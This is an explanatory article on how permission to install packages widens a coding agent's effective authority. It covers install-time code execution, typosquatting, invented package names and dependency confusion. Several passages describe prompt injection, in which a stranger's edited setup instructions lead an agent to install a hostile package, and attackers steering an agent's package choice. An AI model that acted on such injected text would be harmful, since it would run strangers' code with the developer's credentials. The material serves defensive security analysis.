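# How the right to install packages widens what a coding agent can do

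## What does permission to install packages add to a coding agent's powers?

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands to finish a programming task, such as fixing a bug or setting up a project on a new machine. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI are examples. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, carries out the edits and commands in that text, returns the commands' output to the model, and determines which commands need a person's approval first.

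Programming tasks often require packages, which are bundles of reusable code published for others to use. A package manager, such as npm for JavaScript or pip for Python, installs packages after downloading them from a registry, a server that stores them. JavaScript's main registry is also called npm, and Python's is PyPI, the Python Package Index. Each project has a manifest, a file that lists the packages it needs. A manifest often gives a range of acceptable versions, so two installs a week apart can fetch different code. A lockfile prevents this by fixing the exact version of every package, usually with a checksum that reveals any change to the contents.

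Packages also need other packages. Those named in the manifest are the project's direct dependencies, and any others that these need, whether directly or through other packages, are indirect (or transitive) dependencies. The package manager installs them all, so an agent that asks for one package may receive dozens, most of which appear neither in its command nor in the manifest.

### Permission and authority

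The security paper *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes a program's "permission" from its "authority". Permission covers the actions a program may perform on things it can access directly, while authority covers every effect it can cause, including those it causes through permitted interactions with other programs.

Miller's doctoral dissertation, *Robust Composition* (2006), gives an example with two programs, Alice and Bob. Alice may write to the computer's password file. Bob may not, but he may send messages to Alice, who writes whatever text he sends into the file. Bob therefore has full authority to write the file despite having no permission to do so. Neither program has broken a rule, and a check of Bob's permissions would find nothing wrong. A coding agent's effective authority likewise covers everything it can bring about, including through the code and services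 that its permitted actions trigger.

Effective authority is hard to calculate, and Miller sets out what an analyst can do instead. Suppose the rule is that Bob must never reach a certain file. Looking up Bob's current permissions is trivial but unsafe, because the lookup misses indirect routes. Working out Bob's eventual authority (EA) exactly is intractable, because it depends on how every program along every route will behave. Two larger sets are easier to compute. One comes from the layout of permissions alone (TA), on the assumption that programs may pass along anything they can. The other also uses what the analyst knows about the behaviour of some of the programs (BA). They nest:

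EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

If the file is outside BA, it is also outside EA, and the rule holds. BA is the more useful bound, since using TA means rejecting many harmless arrangements. But using BA requires knowing how the code behaves, and nobody knows that about a package they have not examined. The analyst must then use TA and assume that the package's code will do anything its process can do. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues later proposed formal definitions of these bounds in *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016).

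On an ordinary computer, a program runs with all the authority of the person who started it. Miller and Shapiro give the example of Solitaire, which needs only to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save one file, but could search that person's email without violating any rule of the operating system. Code from a package likewise has all of a developer's authority when an agent runs it under the developer's account.

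### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes another classic case, in which a program misused its authority on someone else's behalf. The compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a licence to write files in its own directory so that it could collect usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the place to put debugging output, the compiler overwrote it. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had the licence, even though the licence was meant for collecting statistics.

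Hardy traces the loss to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who started it and its own licence. The compiler could not indicate which one it was relying on when it opened a file. Tymshare added a way to switch between them, but some applications soon needed more than two.

A coding agent has a similar weakness. It holds the developer's access to files and credentials, and it reads text written by people who lack that access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy. Prompt injection is text placed where an agent will read it so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The agent then acts on a stranger's words with the user's authority. For example, a stranger who cannot install anything on the developer's laptop could still get a package installed there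 by editing a project's setup instructions, if the agent follows them.

Hardy's article also mentions a related problem, the Trojan horse, in which a program gets the authority of whoever runs it. This problem matters more for packages because it does not depend on any confusion. Even if the agent picks exactly the package the developer wanted, from the right registry, the package's code runs with whatever access the agent's process has.

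### An agent with three permissions

Suppose an agent is allowed to read the project's files, run its existing tests, and install packages, but not to edit files or run any other command. The harness runs on the developer's laptop under the developer's own account, and nothing confines the programs it starts.

| Permission | What the agent does with it | What the author of a newly installed package can do through it |
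|---|---|---|
| Read project files | Reads the source code and the manifest | Put text in front of the agent, if the package's files land in the project folder |
| Run the tests | Starts the existing test suite | Run code whenever the tests load the package |
| Install packages | Gives the package manager a name | Run code during the install, where the package manager allows it, and bring in further packages |

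A package's author can open the developer's cloud credentials, contact an outside server and change source code, though nothing in the left-hand column lets the agent do any of these. *Practical Agentic Software Supply Chain Security* (Monperrus, 2026) points out that a compromised install script runs as the developer, not in an isolated sandbox. The package's code can therefore edit the source files even when the agent has no editing rights.

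The added risk comes from the permission to install packages rather than the permission to run tests. Tests also run with the developer's full access, but without install rights they can run only the project's own code and the packages already on the machine. Install rights let them also run code from anyone who can publish a package that the agent might choose, or that one of its choices might need.

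*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) describes package installation as a chain of delegations. The developer gives the agent a task, the agent finds an install command in the project's files, the package manager fetches whatever the command names, and the resulting code runs in the developer's environment. No step compares the package's name, source and version with what the developer intended. Developers who type the command themselves might notice an odd name or unfamiliar address before pressing enter, but they lose that chance when the agent's commands need no approval.

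### How far the trust spreads

Installing an average npm package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, according to *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019). The researchers traced each package's direct and indirect dependencies to find all the other packages its users implicitly trust. They then counted everyone with the right to publish new versions of those packages.

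Their data end in April 2018, when the registry held 676,539 packages. Between 2011 and 2018, the average number of direct dependencies rose only from 1.3 to 2.8, but this pushed the average number of indirect dependencies to about 80. Each of 391 maintainers could affect more than 10,000 packages, and 20 maintainers together could reach more than half the registry. Zimmermann and colleagues note that JavaScript does not contain a bad package in a dependency tree, because every package runs with the full privileges of the application that loads it.

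These figures are out of date, but researchers still rely on them. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026), for example, repeats the 79. The registry has since more than doubled in size, to 1,566,434 packages in a September 2023 snapshot that *Pinning Is Futile* (2025) uses to simulate attacks.

The best recent count, in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025), uses a much smaller sample. Arafat resolved the full dependency trees of 50 popular projects from each of ten package ecosystems.

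| Ecosystem | Mean packages per project | Largest project |
|---|---|---|
| npm (JavaScript) | 83.7 | 785 |
| Maven (Java) | 80.3 | 450 |
| PyPI (Python) | 10.2 | 57 |

The npm mean is close to the 2018 average, but Arafat includes development dependencies, the packages that only a project's own programmers need, and the 2018 average leaves them out. The newer method is arguably the better guide for a coding agent, which works inside the project and often installs those packages too. Projects also vary widely around these averages. For example, 20 of the 50 npm projects had no direct dependencies.

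Python's dependency trees are smaller, but they still include code from many people. *I Know What You Imported Last Summer* (2021) applied the same maintainer measure to PyPI and found that, as of 2019, the 10,000 most popular packages each depended on code from an average of 49 maintainers.

### The objection from the command line

Many coding agents are far less restricted than the one with three permissions, because they can run any command. Even without install rights, such an agent can download a script from the internet and run it, which is Monperrus's main concern. It can also read a credentials file or send it elsewhere.

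In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) listed 599 outcomes, such as reading a credentials file or deleting a file outside the project, and worked out which ones various agents could bring about under different settings. OpenCode's Plan mode blocks ordinary file editing but keeps the command line, and it could reach the same 537 outcomes as the less restricted Build mode. Gemini CLI's Plan mode has no command line and could reach only 76, compared with 552 in its other modes. So once an agent has a command line, smaller restrictions may change very little, and a ban on the package manager alone would leave other ways to fetch and run code.

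Install rights give no new permission to an agent that can already run commands, but they change who writes the code that runs. Without package installs, the agent runs commands that the model has written, and a person can read them in the log. The model may make mistakes or be misled by injected text, but outsiders can influence the commands only through it. An install command shows little more than a package's name. The package's code comes from publishers whom neither the developer nor the model has dealt with, and who can change it in the next version.

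Chen and colleagues use the term "authority replication" for cases where an additional participant gains the ability to bring about the same outcomes independently. They apply it to agents that start other agents and do not count package publishers as participants, but it also fits a publisher whose code runs under the developer's account well. Installing a single package can increase the number of people able to cause the same set of outcomes, perhaps by dozens.

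For a tightly restricted agent, the list of outcomes grows too. Gemini CLI's Plan mode is limited to 76 outcomes because it cannot start arbitrary programs. If its developers added an unconfined install command, code from a package could start those programs, which would allow much of what the lack of a command line had ruled out. An install command therefore adds the most authority to agents that are otherwise the most tightly restricted.

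### Three points of control

A harness or package manager can reduce this gain without forbidding installs. In a mediated install, something other than the agent decides what may be installed, what may run, or what the running code can reach. Miller and Shapiro describe a general mechanism, the loader, that brings new code into a running system. It helps to separate these decisions because it takes two inputs, the code and a list of what the code can access from the start. An ordinary install accepts the code from whoever controls the package's name and gives it access to the developer's whole account, but a harness or package manager could restrict both inputs.

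Controlling what an agent installs means limiting the names, sources and versions of packages. Package managers have begun to build in such limits. According to *package manager trends* (2026), npm 12 by default refuses packages from code repositories or arbitrary web addresses instead of a registry. Composer, the package manager for PHP, now checks packages against a feed of known malware.

According to *package manager trends*, npm 12 blocks install scripts, which the package manager runs during installation, unless the user has listed the package as an exception. The block does not apply to code that runs later, when the tests load the package.

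Controlling what the running code can reach means limiting its access to files, credentials and network connections. Miller and Shapiro illustrate the principle with two Unix commands that can copy a file. "cp" receives two file names, so it needs access to every file the user can use in order to open them. "cat", with its input and output redirected, receives two files that are already open and needs access to nothing else. Most installs today resemble "cp", but an install in an isolated environment that holds no credentials and can contact only a registry is closer to "cat".

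Each control gives only partial protection. If the agent with three permissions may install only approved packages, anyone who takes over an approved package still gets access to the developer's whole account. If the package manager blocks install scripts, that may only delay hostile code until the tests run. Keeping credentials out of the environment protects them from any package, but a hostile package can still tamper with the project's files if it can write to them.

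## What code runs during an install, and with whose rights?

For a coding agent, an install is a single command that succeeds or fails, but the package manager carries it out in several steps. It works out which packages and versions it needs, downloads and unpacks them, builds any that are not ready to use, and runs their install scripts. Later, the project's tests or programs import the packages, which loads their code. A package's author can get code to run during most of these steps, and that code normally has the same rights as the agent's own process.

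### From the name to the first import

When the agent asks for a package, the package manager looks up the available versions, picks one that fits the manifest, and does the same for every dependency. With npm, this usually only requires reading data from the registry. Packages stored in Git repositories have been an exception. npm (2026) explained in a proposal to the Node.js developers that such a package could run code while npm was fetching it, even if the user had turned install scripts off. This is why npm 12 refuses Git packages by default.

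A Python package can come as a wheel, which is ready to install, or as a source distribution, which pip must first build into a wheel. To choose which packages to install, pip needs each one's metadata, including its dependencies. According to pip's *Build System Interface*, pip gets a source distribution's metadata through the package's build system, so it runs code that the package's author wrote or chose. That code can run before pip has a full list of what it will install.

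Installing a wheel only downloads it and copies its files to disk. *Python Package Installation Attacks*, by the security company Veracode, describes wheels as renamed zip files whose code does not run when pip unpacks them. But if any package in the wheel's dependency tree exists only as a source distribution, the install will run code.

To build a source distribution, pip creates a temporary environment, installs the build tools there, and has the build system produce a wheel. The pip documentation calls this environment "isolated", meaning that its Python packages are separate from the user's, so a build that needs an old version of a tool does not change the user's own copy. This isolation provides no security, since the build code still runs under the same account as pip and can open the same files. The build tools are packages too, so their developers' code also runs during the install.

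Installing with pip "involves running arbitrary code from distributions" by default, according to pip's *Secure installs*. Users can tell pip to accept only wheels, in which case the install fails if a package has no wheel. Setuptools' *Drawbacks of installing source distributions (sdist) and how to improve reproducibility* suggests using those failures to find the packages that need attention.

npm also builds some packages. Those with parts written in C or C++ often include a file named binding.gyp, which describes how to compile them. As npm's *scripts* page explains, npm compiles such a package automatically if it has no install or preinstall script of its own. A package can therefore start a build without listing any script.

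During an install, npm runs a package's preinstall, install and postinstall scripts in that order. It passes each one to the operating system's command shell, so a script can start any program, not only JavaScript. npm tells package authors that they should almost never write a preinstall or install script, and that the only valid reason is to compile code for the machine it will run on.

In July 2026, version 8.14.0 of the npm package jscrambler contained a preinstall script that started a credential-stealing program. SC Media's *Jscrambler npm package version 8.14.0 contained a malicious infostealer* (2026) reports that installing this version started the program even if no code imported the package.

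If none of the package's code has run by then, its author gets another chance when the project imports the package, because importing a Python or JavaScript module runs the code in it. An agent that installs a package and then runs the tests may trigger that import only seconds later.

Python also runs code from startup files. Each time Python starts, it reads the .pth files in the folder of installed packages and runs any line that begins with "import". According to Python's *site* documentation, these lines run whether or not anything uses the package. A wheel can contain such a file, so an install that runs no code can still add code that runs the next time anyone starts Python. The agent with three permissions would trigger that code by running tests unrelated to the new package. Attackers put a startup file into a malicious release of LiteLLM, a Python library for calling language models.

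Python 3.15 adds a second kind of startup file, ending in .start. Like .pth files, these run every time Python starts, but they name the functions to run instead of containing lines of code. Python's developers accepted this design on 24 April 2026, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *What is PEP 829?*. They want to make startup code easier to audit, because with .pth files "it is difficult to know exactly what gets executed", according to Python's release notes.

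### Defaults in four ecosystems

A package for the programming language Rust can include a program called build.rs, which Rust's package manager, Cargo, compiles and runs before compiling the package itself. Debian, a Linux distribution, uses packages for the operating system's own software. These can include maintainer scripts, which Debian's package manager runs before or after it unpacks or removes a package.

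| Code from the package's author | When it runs | Current default | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm install scripts | After unpacking | npm 12 blocks them unless the project allows them; npm 11 runs them | The user's |
| npm native builds (binding.gyp) | After unpacking | Same as for install scripts | The user's |
| Python source distribution | While pip collects metadata and builds | Runs | The user's |
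| Python wheel | Not during the install | Nothing to run | – |
| Python startup file | Every time Python starts | Runs | The user's |
| Imported module, in Python or JavaScript | When a program loads it | Runs | The user's |
| Cargo build script (build.rs) | When Cargo builds the project | Runs | The user's |
| Debian maintainer script | Before or after unpacking or removal | Runs | Root, the administrator account |

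"The user" here is whoever starts the package manager. If an administrator starts npm, pip or Cargo, the code may have an administrator's rights.

The npm rows depend on which version a machine has. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced the new default with the release of npm 12. However, most people get npm with Node.js, and NodeSource (2026) lists npm 11.18.0 as the version in Node.js 26.6.0, released around the start of August. The list of approved scripts is only advisory in npm 11, whose documentation confirms that scripts not on the list still run.

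npm 12 also applies its block only to dependencies. It still runs the install scripts of the project itself, on the assumption that developers trust their own code. That assumption fails when an agent sets up a repository that the developer has just downloaded from a stranger.

Nearly every other entry in the table runs by default, for ordinary reasons. Some packages have to compile code for the processor they will run on, and a module that did not run when imported would be useless. An agent can avoid running build code by installing only wheels, but no setting lets it use a package without running the package's code.

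### What the code inherits

When one program starts another, the new program normally runs under the same user account and receives a copy of the first one's environment variables, which are named settings that often include passwords and access keys. In an install, the harness usually starts a shell, the shell starts the package manager, and the package manager starts the script. Unless one of these programs removes some rights or variables, the script has the same ones as the harness.

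Bagmar and Saraf note that a coding agent's process inherits the developer's full environment, including API keys (secret codes that give a program access to an online service), cloud credentials and settings for the version-control program Git. The environment may also contain the key the harness uses to reach its language model.

The account also determines which files the script can open. On a typical laptop, these include the developer's other projects, the private keys for logging in to servers, and the logins saved by cloud providers' tools. The script can also change any file the developer can change, including the coding agent's own settings. Some credentials are protected by a prompt for a password or a touch on a hardware key. Many developers avoid this protection for everyday work, and an agent working alone could not answer the prompt.

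The script needs a network connection to send anything out. An install usually has one, since the package manager must reach the registry, and an ordinary laptop does not restrict which addresses a program can contact.

A harness can ask a person for approval before it runs the install command, but a script inside the package does not go through the harness when it opens a file or contacts a server. The operating system handles those requests, and it gives the script the same rights as the developer. One approval of the install command therefore covers everything that any script in the dependency tree does.

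### Is this "near-root power"?

Whether an install gives strangers near-root power over a machine, as people sometimes say, depends on the package manager and where it runs. Root, the administrator account on Linux and similar systems, can read and change every file, replace system programs and load code into the kernel, the core of the operating system.

Debian's maintainer scripts run as root because installing system software means writing to protected folders. A coding agent can trigger them during ordinary programming tasks, for example by installing a missing system library that a Python package needs. Only approved developers can upload to Debian's own archive, whereas anyone can open an account on npm or PyPI and publish packages. The scripts with the greatest rights therefore come from a comparatively small group, unless the agent adds a package source from outside Debian.

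A container is an isolated environment that has its own files but shares the kernel of the machine it runs on. Processes in a container run as root unless someone starts them as another user, according to a bug report about npm on GitHub. This root user controls everything inside the container but normally not the machine outside it. According to earlier npm documentation, when root started npm, the scripts would run as the owner of the working folder instead. npm has since removed that passage as obsolete, so anyone running npm as root should assume that the scripts may run as root too.

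An ordinary npm or pip install on a laptop runs with the developer's rights, so its code cannot read other users' private files or replace system programs. Some attacks would benefit from administrator rights. According to SC Media, the program in jscrambler could load small programs into the Linux kernel, which ordinarily requires those rights. If the developer's account can run administrator commands without a password, so can a script running under it. In Miller's terms, the script then has the authority of root without the permission.

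For most attackers, though, root would add little, because the credentials they want belong to the user. Trent (2026), in *The Developer Is the New Perimeter*, lists what one family of npm attacks collected in 2026:

- tokens for GitHub and for publishing on npm
- cloud credentials and keys for logging in to servers
- passwords saved in browsers
- the settings of AI coding tools.

A developer can normally read all of these without administrator rights, and so can an install script. The jscrambler program looked for much the same things, as well as cryptocurrency wallets.

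Stealing credentials and other secrets was the main aim in about 52.5% of software supply-chain incidents, according to a report by the research group Rubrik Zero Labs cited in *From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach* (Trent, 2026). With a stolen cloud login, an attacker can work from another computer and no longer needs any rights on the developer's machine. Trent describes cases in which attackers went on to gain administrator access to a victim's cloud account within days.

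Package code runs with the rights of whoever runs the install. On a developer's laptop, those rights are less than root, but they often include access to systems far more valuable than the laptop.

### The same install in three settings

Suppose an agent uses the same command to install a charting package in three different environments. Each time, the package manager runs the same hostile install script from one of the package's indirect dependencies.

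| Setting | The script's account | What the script can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's laptop | The developer's own | Cloud and server logins, browser data, every project on the machine |
| Build server with publishing credentials | The build job's | Publishing and deployment credentials, the software being built |
| Container with no secrets | Often root, inside the container | The project's files, the container itself, anything the network allows |

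The laptop exposes the widest range of things, because people use it for more than one project and often for private matters. It also stays in use after the install, so hostile code can set itself to run again later, as the jscrambler program did on Windows and macOS.

A build server is a machine that automatically tests and packages software whenever its source code changes. It has no browser history and perhaps only one project. Many companies delete the machine after each job, which limits how long hostile code can stay, but a script can copy a credential in seconds. *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in June 2026, attackers added malicious code to 32 packages in the section of the npm registry reserved for the software company Red Hat, to steal cloud credentials and secrets from build systems.

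An attacker who steals publishing credentials can release a malicious version of the victim's package. The package's users, who have no connection with the original install, then run it on their laptops and build servers. Trent describes the 2026 attacks as self-propagating for this reason. A stolen credential can do much more damage if it belongs to one of the maintainers whose packages, as Zimmermann and colleagues found, reach a large part of the registry.

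In the container, the script may run as root but have access to little worth stealing. It can read the project's source code, which matters if the code is confidential, and use the machine's computing power. It can also contact other computers on the same network, some of which may accept requests from inside the company without a password. It can do far less harm than the script on the laptop, even though it has more rights over the machine it runs on.

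If the developer later copies the project's files to the laptop and runs them there, any code the script added to them runs with the developer's rights. Keeping secrets out of the container also takes care, because a harness running inside it needs a key for the language model and perhaps a token for uploading the finished work. If the developer shares the home folder with the container so that familiar tools will work, the script can reach most of what it could on the laptop. Isolation designs differ mainly in how they handle these needs.

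### Why a review of the changes misses it

A developer who did not watch the install may review the agent's work afterwards, usually by reading a diff, a line-by-line list of changes to the project's files. The diff shows the install as a new line in the manifest and new entries in the lockfile. It does not show the package's own code, because developers normally leave the folder of installed packages out of version control.

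Even a complete diff would show only which files changed, not what a script did. *While the Coding Agent Is Still Setting Up the Environment*, a commentary on Bagmar and Saraf's study, points out that a hostile package can run its script without altering any of the project's source code. For example, a script can read a credentials file and send it to a server without changing anything in the repository.

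A reviewer could catch some attacks by using the lockfile to find the exact version of each package and reading its code, but could miss others. The tools that pip installs to build a source distribution go into a temporary folder, so they may have run code without appearing among the installed packages. Scripts can also download more files while they run. npm's documentation lists fetching remote resources among the normal uses of a script that prepares a package, so a download is not suspicious in itself. The server may also send something different by the time a reviewer looks.

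The agent's log may not show what an install script did. Since version 7, npm has run packages' scripts in the background and hidden their output unless the user asks to see it. If a script steals credentials, the log can show only that the install succeeded. To find out what happened, developers need a record of the programs that started during the install and the connections they made, which ordinary package managers do not keep.

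Agents sometimes notice a problem only after issuing the install command. In Bagmar and Saraf's tests with misleading package names, this happened in 68 of the 91 runs in which agents tried to install the wrong package. If the package had been hostile, its install-time code would already have run by then.

Stopping the install or removing the package does not undo the theft of credentials. Trent, citing the security company Qualys, reports that attackers who compromised 323 packages, mostly for drawing charts, obtained credentials even when the victim cancelled the install after the script started. Trent advises developers to treat the whole machine as breached. They then have to replace every credential the script could have read, including those for projects the agent never touched.

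## How does an agent come to install the wrong package?

An agent can ask for the wrong name, or it can ask for the right name and receive a package from the wrong source. When the name is wrong, the registry delivers what the agent requested, but the developer needed something else. When the source is wrong, the package manager finds the right name in a registry where a stranger controls it. Unlike a wrong name, a wrong source often leaves no trace in the install command, because the package manager's settings determine where it looks. (An agent may also pick an outdated version of the right package, which is a separate problem.)

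### Mistyped and misremembered names

Typosquatting means publishing a package under a name that people easily mistake for a well-known package's name. The wrong name can come from a developer's typo, a copied tutorial or a language model, as *typosquatting in package managers* (2025) points out.

Tschacher (2016), in *typosquatting package managers*, measured how often people install such packages. For a bachelor's thesis at the University of Hamburg, Tschacher uploaded 214 of them to PyPI, npm and RubyGems, the Ruby package registry. Each contained a harmless program that ran during installation and reported back to a university server.

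The server received 45,334 requests from 17,289 distinct internet addresses. There were fewer installs than requests, mainly because pip ran each package's setup code twice. The number of addresses is therefore the better measure of reach, although several machines can share one address. The test ran from early November 2015 to late January 2016, according to Help Net Security's *How programmers can be tricked into running bad code*. *Typosquatting in package repositories* (Edge, 2016) puts its two phases at roughly two months in total. Bagmar and Saraf incorrectly report 45,334 installations in two weeks, because they count requests as installs and give the period for a single package.

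At least 43.6% of those addresses ran the code with administrator rights. Very few people visited the web page that explained the experiment, so most probably never noticed their mistake.

The most successful package was called urllib2, after a module that came with Python and needed no install. It accounted for about a fifth of all the installs. Another popular one was bs4, the name programmers import when they use the package beautifulsoup4. In both cases, people spelled a correct name properly but used it in the wrong place.

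Packages whose names are ordinary misspellings can also be installed widely if they stay in the registry long enough. tweedge's *typosquatting nltk on pypi* describes a harmless package whose name swapped two letters of nltk, a language-processing library. Before PyPI's maintainers removed it after about seven months, it had been installed 28,839 times from 10,938 addresses.

A coding agent copies package names from files in which people have made these mistakes. Someone has registered a misspelling of the popular package tqdm on PyPI. Bagmar and Saraf found this misspelling in over 960 Python dependency files on GitHub, a rough count that includes copies of projects. They also report about 1.8 million downloads a month for sklearn, a placeholder package with a message to install scikit-learn instead. Programmers import scikit-learn under the name sklearn, so people confuse the two names,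 as they do with bs4. If a project's files contain such an error, an agent that sets up the project can install the wrong package without choosing any name itself.

### Names that models invent

A language model can also produce a plausible name for a package that has never existed. In slopsquatting, someone notices such a name, registers it, and waits for the model to suggest it to other people.

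*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models invent package names. The researchers gave 16 models questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow and tasks based on the descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. The researchers collected package names from any install commands in the output, and also asked each model which packages its code and the original task required. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from lists of all PyPI and npm packages as of 10 January 2024.

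The models in the study generated 2.23 million package names, of which 440,445 (19.7%) were invented, with 205,474 different names among them. Commercial models invented 5.2% of their package names on average, and open models 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. These models are now old, but the study also examined characteristics of the invented names that affect how easily an attacker could use them.

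Many of the invented names recur. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. An attacker can therefore look for names that a model will keep suggesting. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real package's name, and 48.6% differed by six or more, so a filter for misspellings would miss most of them. Of the invented Python names, 8.7% were the names of real JavaScript packages.

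Finding out whether people install packages under such names is harder. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Lanyado, a researcher at the company Lasso Security, describes a test from early 2024 with the name "huggingface-cli", which models often recommended. A command has this name, but the package that provides it is called something else. Lanyado uploaded an empty package under the name, and a second package with a meaningless name to estimate how many downloads came from automated scanners. In three months, the first package received over 30,000 downloads that Lanyado considered authentic. The setup instructions in a repository for research by the Chinese company Alibaba even included installing it.

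*Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower figure, over 15,000 downloads between December 2023 and March 2024, and notes that it is unclear whether generated code caused them. Some people may have guessed the package's name from the command without consulting a model, as others did with urllib2. The test shows that a package with an invented name can attract many downloads, but not how many were due to models.

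In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the prompts from Spracklen and colleagues' study to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Churilov then checked the package names against the live registries in November 2026.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with at least one invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
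| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

The rates for all five models fall between that of the best commercial model of 2024 and that year's commercial average, so the leading companies seem to have made little progress. The comparison is rough, because Spracklen and colleagues got many of their package names by asking the models for them, while Churilov took names from install commands and import statements. The five models may also have seen the old prompts in training, which would make their rates look better than they are.

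Open models have improved most clearly, and DeepSeek V3.2 now performs about as well as the commercial ones. This improvement may not extend to smaller models. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average package hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some of them very small.

All five models that Churilov tested invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of those names could reach users of several companies' models. Churilov suggests that the models learned some of the names from the same tutorials and posts, which refer to packages by a module name or an informal name. If so, the models have learned the same confusion that led people to install urllib2 and bs4.

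People do register invented names, though not often. Of the 2,282 names that matched no existing package when the models produced them, 25 had become real packages about six months later. Churilov did not inspect most of these, and some may be harmless or even registered defensively. One contained malware, and npm removed it. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

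### Does looking a name up solve the problem?

Churilov tested models that answered from memory. A coding agent can check the registry to see whether a package exists, and the install command fails if it doesn't.

Current agents often consult the registry when they add packages. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) tested two agents on 60 programming tasks that left the choice of packages to the agent. One was Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, and the other was OpenCode, running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. For JavaScript, Python, Rust and Go, the agents mostly added packages with commands that look up the latest version in the registry. For Java projects, Opus checked the registry before writing the manifest in 24 of 30 runs, and DeepSeek did so in 14 of 30.

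Sharma and colleagues also built a check into the harness that blocks any manifest entry whose name is not in the registry. The check worked even when they told Claude Code to add a nonexistent package without looking it up. However, they based their tasks on the ten most downloaded packages in each ecosystem, which models can name reliably. The study therefore provides little evidence of how often agents invent names in more obscure tasks.

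These lookups make an invented name mostly harmless as long as nobody has registered it. But an attacker starts by registering the name, and from then on the lookup succeeds. For this reason, Spracklen and colleagues rejected checking names against the registry's list as a defence. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the wrong names produced by small models running on a user's own computer already existed on PyPI, as low-quality packages that occupy a name or resemble a real package.

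Another approach is to show the model some relevant real packages before it answers. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, this reduced the average package hallucination rate for Python from 24.7% to 11.5%, but it helped in only 18 of the 32 combinations of model and language tested.

The risk has probably shrunk for agents that use leading models and check the registry, but neither Churilov nor Sharma and colleagues measured how often such an agent installs a package under an invented name. Churilov's figures allow a rough estimate. If about 4.5% of package mentions are invented, and someone registers about 1% of invented names within six months, then roughly one mention in 2,000 would lead to a newly registered package. Many of those packages may be harmless. But an attacker would choose names that models repeat often, so the average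 could understate the danger from a deliberate attack.

### The right name from the wrong registry

Many companies write packages for their own use and keep them in a private registry. Their projects also need public packages, so developers often set up the package manager to search both that registry and a public one. Dependency confusion occurs when the package manager installs a public package instead of the private one with the same name.

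An agent can install the wrong package when two registries each have a package with the same name, because some package managers pool the versions from both and pick the highest one that the manifest allows. This makes sense if the registries hold copies of the same package, since the highest version is normally the newest, but it fails if different people control the name in each registry.

Suppose a company's private registry holds version 1.4 of a package called acme-billing, and the manifest asks for version 1.4 or later. A stranger publishes version 9.0 of an unrelated package, also called acme-billing, on the public registry. The package manager installs version 9.0, and the stranger's code runs inside the company. Packagist's *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer* describes the problem this way.

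The security researcher Alex Birsan made this technique public in February 2021. According to bram.us' *Dependency Confusion* (2021), Birsan noticed that a manifest from one of PayPal's public projects listed packages that did not exist on the public npm registry, and wondered which package would take priority if someone published one there under the same name.

Birsan used the method to gain access to 35 large technology companies, including Microsoft, Apple, Netflix and Tesla, and earned $130,000 in rewards for reporting security flaws, according to Malwarebytes' *Researcher's audacious hack demonstrates new type of supply-chain attack* (2021). AppleInsider's *Researcher breaches Apple, Microsoft, and others with installer attack* reports that the method compromised several machines on Apple's internal network.

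Birsan's explanation, quoted in *Dependency Confusion* (Hasnain, 2021), covers developers' one-off mistakes on their own machines, misconfigured build servers, and development processes that were vulnerable throughout. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an open-source software organisation, attributes the problem to how people configured their package managers. Its catalogue entry, *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise*, notes that pip has one setting that adds a registry and another that replaces the default. Using the second avoids a choice between public and private versions of the same package.

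In December 2022, the same weakness affected PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. PyTorch relied on an internal package called torchtriton, and someone published a different package under that name on PyPI. Bagmar and Saraf report that the impostor stole environment variables and the SSH keys people use to log in to servers. The victims had followed the standard install instructions, so there was no misspelled name for them to notice.

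Bagmar and Saraf say that dependency-confusion campaigns remain active, but they describe none from 2025 or 2026. The setting that makes pip search an additional registry is still common. In June 2026 they found it in over 5,500 README files, which introduce a project and often explain how to install it, and in over 6,900 Python dependency files.

An attacker can also change where the package manager looks, and then doesn't need to publish a higher version number than the real package. A project's README, dependency file or build settings can specify a registry, so an attacker whose change to one of these is accepted can direct installs to their own server. Bagmar and Saraf note that reviewers tend to regard an additional registry as normal. In their tests, agents were much worse at catching bad sources than bad names.

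### Steering the agent's choice

Agents often choose packages themselves, which gives attackers a reason to influence the text that agents read. Without such influence, an agent is unlikely to recommend an unknown package. *ImportSnare* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 100 times to complete a line of code that imports a machine-learning package, and the model chose the same well-known library every time.

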